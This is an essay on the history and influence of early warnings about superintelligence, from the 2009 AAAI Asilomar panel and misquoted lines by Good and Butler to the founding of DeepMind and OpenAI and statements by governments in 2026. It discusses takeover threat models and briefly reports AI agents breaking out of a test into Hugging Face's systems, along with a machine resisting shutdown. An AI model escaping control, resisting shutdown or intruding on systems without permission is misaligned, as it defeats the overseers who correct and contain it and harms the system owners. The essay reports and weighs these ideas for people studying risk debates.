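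Warwick was partly to blame when his colleagues dismissed him. He predicted human labour camps and gave several different dates for intelligent robots, which made it easy for them to stop listening. But they also dismissed the good part of his case, that machines would overtake people intellectually.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. According to AAAI, the panel was to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about that future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, all established researchers, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. The list does not include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Vassar or Omohundro.

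The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. They gave few reasons, mainly that the biologists had faced urgent developments, whereas AI had advanced smoothly and at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

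Horvitz and Selman cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil by name for utopian hopes, but mentioned only "popular novels and movies" for fears of catastrophe, although Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had all published on the subject by then. The panel reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, but the interim report doesn't name their authors or respond to their arguments. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had struck the panel as too alarmist.

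The panel's advice also seemed inconsistent. Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, and the chairs expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. Yet the group suggested immediately telling the public about the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes. A more useful recommendation was to research how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, as much AI safety work does today.

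In July 2009, a month before the interim report, the New York Times covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", although the experts were planning to reassure the public. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009) quoted the headline and observed that the scientists had supposedly been considering more immediate problems.

### The turn of 2014

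Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014. In August Elon Musk recommended it and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. Good had made the same argument, but Hawking got a very different reception. A writer for The Conversation thought the matter deserved a quick response because someone so "high profile, able and credible" had raised it. The same writer recalled that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, had called the dangers "very serious" in 1967. Solomonoff had expected machine intelligence to arrive so suddenly that people might go from no practical experience of it to a very intelligent machine in about a month. Few people outside the field have heard of his warning,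 although he knew far more about AI than Hawking did.

Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, records that Bill Gates endorsed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and that Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

Vassar explained the delay in the Big Think video by saying that Bostrom's writing from twenty years earlier should have convinced any thoughtful person, but that even a small minority listened only after he had become director of "an incredibly prestigious institute" and written a meticulous book. Big Think illustrated this with an astronomer who spots an asteroid twelve years from impact, but whom nobody believes until she becomes a director. Vassar concluded that the major threat to humanity was that people had no way to agree quickly on compelling conclusions, rather than AI itself.

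The asteroid comparison is poor because other astronomers could observe the asteroid and calculate its orbit, so the first astronomer's job title would soon stop mattering. Nobody could check a claim about superintelligence this way, and people who cannot check a claim reasonably consider who is making it. Prestige therefore affected Bostrom's reception more than it would have affected the astronomer's, but his early readers were also less foolish than Vassar thought. Vassar's own version of the argument had gaps that a careful listener might have noticed.

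The dates don't fit his explanation very well either. Bostrom's institute opened in Oxford in 2005, nine years before the turn, and Turing, Wiener and Good had all been eminent. When Cambridge announced a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the blog post *The last invention* introduced its founders, a philosopher, an astrophysicist and a programmer, as distinguished, but imagined the ultraintelligent machine as the cartoon villain Snidely Whiplash. Their prestige had won them attention, but the post treated their concern as a joke. *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book published in 2025, comes closer to Vassar's view. It credits Bostrom's institute with helping to bring superintelligence into bestseller lists, universities and the United Nations. That could be due to Oxford's name, the work done there, or both.

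Selman explained the change differently. He wrote that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their opinion mainly because machine perception was starting to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that machines would eventually be able to see and hear, and deep learning let them put those methods to use. Deep learning relied on ideas from the mid-1980s, with vastly more data and computing power. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted deep learning's success and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. The panel's confidence in 2009 had therefore rested partly on misjudging how fast the field could move.

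Brundage thought *Superintelligence* itself made a difference. He found it clearer, more rigorous and more complete than earlier treatments, which were mostly conference papers, edited volumes and journalism. Readers who have to assemble an argument from scattered papers can fairly say that nobody has yet made it properly, even if, as Vassar might reply, the ideas were the same.

Each explanation suits a different audience. Newspaper editors knew little about neural networks, but they knew Hawking was famous. AI researchers could see the progress in their own laboratories, and Selman, who co-chaired the sceptical panel, was better placed than Vassar to know what moved them, though he may have flattered them a little, since scientists would rather credit evidence than celebrity. Bostrom's prestige was not enough to persuade many researchers. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*,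 found that many prominent ones still thought his views implausible, and reported that Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suspected that growing complexity might stall AI, which could also explain why whales are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. Bengio changed his mind in 2023, after language models had improved much faster than he expected. Vassar was largely right about why people started paying attention, but progress in AI did more to change researchers' minds.

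His complaint about prestige then spread partly through appeals to prestige. Futurism presented him in its headline as another expert joining Hawking and Musk, and cited his former presidency of MIRI as a sign that he knew "a thing or two" about AI.

### "AGI Quotes" and Barrat's epigraphs

Many people have encountered the early warnings only as single sentences. In 2011 a thread called "AGI Quotes" opened on LessWrong, modelled on the site's monthly collections of quotations about rationality. Contributors posted Butler on machine supremacy, Turing on machines taking control, Cade on the brewer's yeast, Warwick on the human "end game" and Yudkowsky on atoms. Several of the same passages appear in the timeline Muehlhauser posted in March 2012.

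The posts in the thread were varied. One person added a joke conversation with a computer psychotherapist, and another posted a 1922 remark by Havelock Ellis, who wanted machines to be the slaves of men instead of their masters. Ellis was presumably thinking of factories, but his remark reads like a forecast when it appears under the heading "AGI".

Contributors also quoted the other side, including the AAAI panel, but whoever copied the panel's passage replaced several sentences with an ellipsis. In one of the omitted sentences, Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel agreed more research on verifying complex systems would be valuable. These omissions make the panel look more complacent than it was.

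Barrat's *Our Final Invention* brought such statements to a wider audience in 2013. He opens chapters with quotations, including Bostrom on trial and error, Yudkowsky on atoms, and Vassar on Ebola and plutonium. These epigraphs include the speakers' positions but leave out the premises behind their conclusions. For example, Barrat identifies Yudkowsky there as working at MIRI, but does not mention that his sentence comes at the end of a scenario about molecular nanotechnology.

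### Good's missing condition

Barrat was more careful in quoting Good. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter that io9 reprinted, he complained that people who quote the "last invention" sentence nearly always omit its ending, the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. He printed the shortened version first, with an ellipsis, and then restored the rest.

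The complaint had little effect. *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023), a New Statesman review of a new edition of Barrat's book, ends Good's sentence at "need ever make" without an ellipsis to mark the cut. It also changes "ultraintelligent" to "super-intelligent" in the opening line of Good's paper. The contributor who posted the passage to "AGI Quotes" on LessWrong had earlier stopped at the same place, although the site's readers probably cared about the missing condition more than almost anyone.

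Good meant that people would no longer need to invent things because the machine would do it for them, as long as they could control it. Quoting him without that condition turns the sentence into a promise. In a book about extinction, the shortened quotation can also sound like a threat, as if nobody will be left to invent anything.

Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed forecasts, has an entry on I. J. Good that quotes the same paper. It cites his opinion that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, and marks the prediction as closed. The criticism is fair, since he made the prediction and it failed. But the entry places him at Virginia Polytechnic, where he arrived only in 1967. The paper's title page lists his affiliations as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory.

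### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good's paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. In it he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines taking over. Writing in the third person, he added, "He thinks we are lemmings."

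The evidence that Good changed his mind comes from Barrat. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years, gave Barrat a copy after Good died in 2009, and Barrat thought she was probably the only other person who knew it existed. Gray also quotes the passage, but he was reviewing Barrat's book, so his quotation isn't independent evidence. "AGI Quotes" contains a first-person version in which Good calls his old opening "dubious" and says it might have been appropriate during the Cold War. This version independently confirms the change of mind only if it comes from another text by Good, not if someone rewrote the biography in the first person.

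The note is probably genuine. Barrat names the person who gave it to him and the occasion for which Good wrote it, and the note's last line repeats a phrase from the 1965 paper about man building the "deus ex machina in his own image". In 2005 Virginia Tech reissued the opening of Good's paper with "survival" unchanged, but reprints usually keep the original wording, so this is only weak evidence against the note.

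Barrat called the note a U-turn, which goes too far. Good had written in 1959 that such machines might bring utopia or extermination, and in 1970 he described how a machine could outmanoeuvre anybody who tried to switch it off. By 1998 he had become more pessimistic about a danger he had seen since at least 1959. Gray went further than Barrat and said Good feared that machines would rewrite their own programming and escape any rules requiring them to be friendly, but in the passage Barrat quotes, the only reason Good gives for his fear is competition between nations.

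### Butler's joke

Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* begins with Butler's letter of 1863 and lists it as a warning of existential risk. Gray also wrote that Butler "predicted" the supremacy of machines. But in a letter to Charles Darwin dated 11 May 1872, published by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Butler called the theory that machines would supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first developed it "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning". He put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily an ingenious writer can make an absurd proposition plausible.

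Samuel Butler's target was *The Analogy of Religion*, Joseph Butler's 1736 work of theology. He deliberately kept this quiet, partly because explaining it would have spoiled the fun. In an 1872 preface to *Erewhon*, he regretted that some reviewers had thought he was mocking Darwin, and was surprised that none had recognised which book his "specious misuse of analogy" was aimed at.

Butler had a reason to play down his seriousness to Darwin, whom he admired and feared he had offended. He also rewrote the 1863 letter in 1865 and again for the novel. In 1901 he recalled that a second early article, in which he looked at machines from a different point of view, had led him to a theory of life he still believed to be "quite sound". So he was serious about what machines have in common with living things, but there is much less reason to think he was serious about declaring war on them.

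His comparison between machines and evolving species might be a good one even if he made it as a joke, but he is an early example of fear only if he meant it.

### Lists without sources

Popular lists are worse. Know Your Mobile published what it called 100 of the greatest quotes about AI, none with a source. It credits twelve people, including Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton, Tim Berners-Lee and the model Miranda Kerr, with the same sentence, roughly that the danger lies in people becoming too ignorant. Ginni Rometty, the former head of IBM, appears once as Ginni and once as Virginia, with a different sentence each time. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1984 remark comparing thinking machines with swimming submarines appears under his own name and, in different words, under Sebastian Thrun's. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are each credited with a line of the form "The danger is not … but …", and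 neither line is safe to quote without finding the original source.

The same list includes a real quotation, Hawking's sentence from the BBC interview, so readers cannot tell from the page which entries to trust. Even sensible lists contain mistakes, and one dates Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter to 2002. That list's compiler did try to trace a widely copied remark by the futurist Gray Scott about human minds falling behind machines by 2035. Scott could not remember where he had said it but was sure that everyone had misquoted him.

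Quoting these statements carefully takes little effort. One online collection prints the passage about utopia and extermination from Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), gives the page number, 17, and marks the compiler's omissions with brackets.

### Quotations as evidence

An accurate, dated quotation can show that someone expressed a view at a particular time and, if the tone is clear, that he held it. This is enough to refute the claim that nobody worried about intelligent machines before 2014. The quotation does not show that he held the view for the rest of his life, as Good's note and Yudkowsky's change of mind about caution illustrate.

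A list of quotations shows almost nothing about how common a view was. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers. A compiler could quote 100 who fear extinction whether 100 or 6,000 of them do, and the list may look the same in both cases. Estimating how common the fear is requires asking a fair sample of researchers, including those with nothing memorable to say. Despite its faults, the AAAI report is better evidence of what leading researchers thought in 2009 than any number of quotations from people who disagreed with them.

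A list of early statements also cannot show that a view is right. Turing had no evidence in 1951 about the systems of 2026, so his view has to be judged by the reasons he gave, even if his name makes it more memorable. When Muehlhauser posted his timeline, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai doubted that it had been worth Muehlhauser's time, because knowing who first had an idea does little to help anyone decide what to do. Muehlhauser conceded that he had found no good ideas in the old literature that were new to him, but he thought the history could show how often people reach the same conclusion independently.

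The agreement among these early writers is evidence for their view, but weaker than the number of names suggests, because the later writers knew the earlier ones' ideas. Turing referred to Butler's novel, Good had discussed intelligent machines with Turing during the war, and Vinge built on Good.

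## How the early framing shaped later debate

The early writers' arguments are simple enough for people to reach independently, so resemblance alone does not show influence. In this section, a later text counts as influenced by an earlier one if it cites or quotes the earlier text, or if its writer had read it.

A later statement's resemblance to an early one does not prove influence. ControlAI, a campaign group that collects statements about AI risk, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying in 2023 that systems more intelligent than humans will have more power over the world than we do, just as we have more than other species. This is nearly all of Warwick's argument, but the remark does not show that Russell got it from him. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in 2019 that AI was not "going to actively hate humans" but would be too powerful. He may have taken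 this idea from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, or thought of it himself.

Someone may read a warning, agree with it and still do what they would have done anyway. The best evidence that a warning changed a decision is usually the decision-maker's own account, and people are not very reliable about their own motives.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of the founders, Legg, and with helping to connect the company to Thiel, who was already a donor to the Singularity Institute. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in August 2010. In June 2011, when Legg was trying to build human-level AI, an interviewer asked him how likely human extinction was within a year of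 something like it being developed. He said he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

People tend to exaggerate the role of investors who were worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on AI risk, corrected a forum post headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. His fund had missed the first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of DeepMind.

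There is better evidence that the early framing influenced OpenAI. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The post draws directly on earlier work, recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing Altman had seen on the subject. It argues that the machine probably "doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes us out while pursuing another goal, since most goals could use resources that humans are using. Yudkowsky had made a similar point by saying that an AI could use our atoms for something else. Altman compares the machine's indifference to ours when we wash our hands, which we do without any ill will towards the bacteria.

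In a second post, Altman asked governments to regulate AI development. He suggested, for example, that self-improving software might have to wait for human approval before each new iteration. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Amodei and Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a message of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "Almost definitely not," he decided, and in that case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The early warnings had helped to start DeepMind, and fear of Google then helped to start OpenAI. Amodei, who left OpenAI with several colleagues in 2021 to found Anthropic, had read the same literature. In 2017 he mentioned "the Nick Bostrom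 style of fear" that an AGI could destroy humanity, and said he could see no reason in principle why it couldn't happen.

Altman himself has credited Yudkowsky with a role in OpenAI's founding. In a post of 3 February 2023, reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when few respectable people took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023) interprets the post as retaliation, because two months earlier Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman for the coming end of the human race. The phrase "than anyone else" is probably teasing, but Altman is well placed to explain why he started his own company, and his posts from 2015 support his account.

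### Whether the warnings backfired

Critics have concluded that if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, one of the main results of his career was to bring it closer. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* lists his part in both companies among the signs of his influence, although he wants them closed.

Altman's email gave the founders' first reply, that AI was coming anyway, so it was better for careful people to build it. He added a second reply when OpenAI launched with a promise to share its work. He expected that, just as the good majority of humans together contain the occasional Dr Evil, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors", and that this would be safer than having one AI far more powerful than anything else.

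Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) responded to OpenAI's announcement within a week. It argued that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, there will be many systems of about equal ability, the main worry will be who owns them, and openness will help. But in the "hard takeoff" that Bostrom had described, a machine as clever as a cow in January might surpass everyone soon afterwards, with no systems of similar ability to restrain it. The version reprinted by the Future of Life Institute also mocks both sides for asking who will "use" a superintelligence, as if it were a microwave oven. OpenAI later stopped publishing its strongest models.

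The first reply is partly right. The neural networks that transformed the field in 2012 came from university researchers whose work didn't depend on the extropians, and Google was already hiring them. There would still have been a race without Yudkowsky. But it might have started later or gone more slowly, since founders of two of the leading companies were thinking about his and Bostrom's arguments. Anyone who wants to enter a race can also justify it by saying the race will happen anyway, and each person who acts on this adds to the competition.

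### The public statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever, Bill Gates and several hundred others signed it.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk cites no earlier work, but the people behind it connect it to Bostrom. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, knew Bostrom's work, as did Altman and Gates, who both signed the statement. The statement also calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority", a phrase that appears in the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk. The shared phrase is suggestive but doesn't establish influence by itself.

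The sentence does not mention superintelligence, a mistaken goal or an intelligence explosion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes to extinction discussed in the literature. In one, people use AI to make something like an engineered virus, and in the other, an AI pursues goals of its own. A signatory could have had either in mind. This made the sentence easy to sign, but it also means the signatures are not evidence that the signatories agreed with Yudkowsky or Bostrom about how the disaster would happen. Swoboda and colleagues also found that writers on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk interchangeably, so Bostrom's careful definition has largely disappeared from the debate he helped start.

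The 2023 sentence had named a danger but no remedy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, went further and proposed a conditional form of relinquishment. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its definition of superintelligence, a system that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, is close to Bostrom's of 1998. There is again a personal link, as the institute's president, Max Tegmark, discussed Bostrom's ideas at length in his book *Life 3.0*. But the statement lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment and the loss of civil liberties before extinction, and signatories did not have to agree on which danger justified the prohibition. They ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks,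 to Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and Prince Harry.

### What governments said in 2026

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), or "How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance". One sentence says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect during an "intelligence explosion", and that there might even be major risks to human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

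The Qiushi essay cites neither Good nor Bostrom, so the sentence is not clear evidence of their influence, though it resembles a summary of their work. It is also uncertain whether the key phrase refers to Good's "intelligence explosion". Chinese writers usually translate that term as 智能爆炸, using the word for an explosion. Qiushi uses 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

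The essay draws on a speech by Xi Jinping, who told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that countries must build systems of law, monitoring and emergency response and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the translation given by ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. 青原 repeats that passage almost word for word. The early ideas may well have reached Beijing, since Chinese researchers read the English literature, but the essay is evidence only that they are now common enough to be stated without a citation.

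The essay's warning about survival is also only one sentence, at the end of a paragraph about faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The next paragraph is a complaint that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of the large models and 91 per cent of the venture capital. The essay proposes starting with uncontroversial projects such as disaster relief and public health, and does not call for anyone to slow down. Still, the editors evidently thought the warning worth repeating, because they kept it in a shorter version they published on 27 November, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

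An earlier Chinese statement has a clearer link to the American debate. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about such warnings on 15 September, he said that China had "noted recent remarks by some in the US AI industry" and wanted safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control.

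The American government, meanwhile, adopted the vocabulary of the early warnings while rejecting their argument. Trump announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", according to the Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. Four days later he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and compared the fear that "everybody's going to be dead" to global warming, which he considers a hoax (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). An executive order of 29 September gave regulators 60 days to define the new term (*Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Officials in Washington now use Bostrom's word for whatever they used to call AI. By 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump was speaking of "joint guardrails".

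### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The oldest complaint about the early framing is that it draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, faked images and the loss of privacy. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it. A House of Lords committee also thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article itself doubts that either side of the argument has much to say about people in poorer countries, and gives the example of Kenya, where disinformation was a serious problem before language models existed.

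A subtler argument is that AGI gets attention because the stories about it are good. One of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books and said they made AGI easy to talk about. The paperclip machine is more memorable than a biased credit score, but being easy to talk about does not make AGI the greatest risk.

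Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with another 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, all about either AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

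If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the changes. The adjusted *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating after headlines about extinction | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
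|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms would matter | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
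| Immediate harms are likely | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which was small, just missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger study that followed. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

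These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes ordinary readers forget about bias. But a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a parliamentary committee that has time for ten hearings and spends four on extinction has only six left for everything else, even if every member cares about bias as much as before. The experiments also measured opinions just after a single reading, so they cannot show the effect of years of such headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but says that it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which many of the critics had been worried about.

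Swoboda and colleagues tried to reconstruct the institutional version of the argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future, all of which distracts from present harm. They found no evidence for the first step. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that the release of ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. These are fair points, though one of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. The reconstruction also puts the burden of proof on the critics. Counting the hearings, grants and officials on each side could settle the question, but nobody has done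 so.

The framing may also fail to move people, which gives campaigners a separate reason to doubt it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in an extinction story that concerns them personally. Events in September 2026 make this look less certain. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Coxon's resignation post had 153 million views in 36 hours. Viewing a post takes far less commitment than joining a campaign, but people may respond differently to a warning from someone who has just given up his job than to a test message in a survey.

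### Slow loss instead of sudden takeover

Other critics accept that AI might lead to disaster but think the early writers described the wrong kind of disaster. Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky mostly imagined a single machine that quickly becomes overwhelmingly powerful. In the January 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could lose control of its future without any machine seizing it.

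One argument holds that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and law, and partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. On this view, if AI can do all of this better and more cheaply, these systems lose a reason to serve people. Changes in each system then make the others worse. For example, companies that no longer employ many people lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws speed up the replacement of people by AI.

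Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 pounds from taxes on people's work. If all the workers strike, it loses most of its income within weeks, so it has to listen to them. After automation, it raises 90 pounds from companies that run on AI and only 10 from workers, so a general strike is just a nuisance. Workers have lost this power without anyone breaking a law or abolishing an election. Some oil-rich states already work roughly like this, and their governments tend not to listen to their citizens.

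This idea is close to what Whitby and Oliver called "cultural reliance", and closer still to Bostrom's "whimper" of 2002, in which competition slowly eliminates whatever we value. Kulveit had been a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, so the idea developed within the tradition it corrects. Its advantage over the older picture is that it doesn't require the machines to have bad goals, since each may do just what its owner asks. Its weak point is the assumption that people won't use their power while they still have it. Voters could tax the companies early on and share out the proceeds. The argument needs a reason why they wouldn't, and competition between countries is the best candidate.

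The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks in "Two Types of AI Existential Risk" (*Philosophical Studies*). A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance and economic disruption, which weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. If she is right, much of the dispute over whether existential risk distracts from present harms is mistaken, because reducing present harms also helps prevent an existential catastrophe. But weakened societies usually recover, as Europe did after the Black Death. To be existential in Bostrom's sense, the collapse would have to be permanent, and it is harder to see how surveillance and disinformation could cause that than how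 a hostile superintelligence could.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both pictures in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They separate inventing a method from building products with it and from people using those products. A method can improve in months, but factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. Law and caution slow adoption further in safety-critical work. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, much as Whitby and Oliver did, and argue that people can keep deciding how much power to give AI. They would therefore rather make society more resilient than restrict who may have the technology.

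Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption has held up fairly well. In autumn 2026 the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao pointed out that enormous spending on AI had still brought few productivity gains outside the information technology industry. Their argument about power has done worse. It assumes that AI gets power when somebody decides to hand it over, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems without anybody's permission. The attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a new program, but an AI that breaks into a system doesn't need anyone to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the intrusion was caught and the damage repaired, as their emphasis on resilience would suggest, and so far that is true.

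### Rogue machines or powerful people

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) writes that what matters is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) confers, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines". He therefore thinks the argument over whether machines will turn on us is beside the point. He builds on Bostrom too, but on a later idea, the "vulnerable world hypothesis", that there may be some cheap and easy technology that can kill most of humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a recipe for ruin. Nobody knows whether one exists, but if it does, a superintelligence that speeds up science would find it sooner.

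Nielsen's example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and passes between people who feel well. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the 1990s, had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists. A well-behaved AI would refuse the request, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone making a pandemic virus. Nielsen thinks this problem is inherent. Everyone can agree on a clear target like "understand the world as deeply as possible", but people will always disagree about which truths a machine should withhold, and armies will want theirs to withhold none.

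His worry can be expressed as a probability. If *n* people can get a recipe for ruin, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. The last column shows the chance if safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts.

| People with access | Chance in a year | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
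| 10 million | Over 99.99% | 9.5% |

Safeguards help a great deal in every row, but they aren't nearly enough in the last one, even though no machine there has disobeyed anyone. Joy had made much the same point about small groups in 2000.

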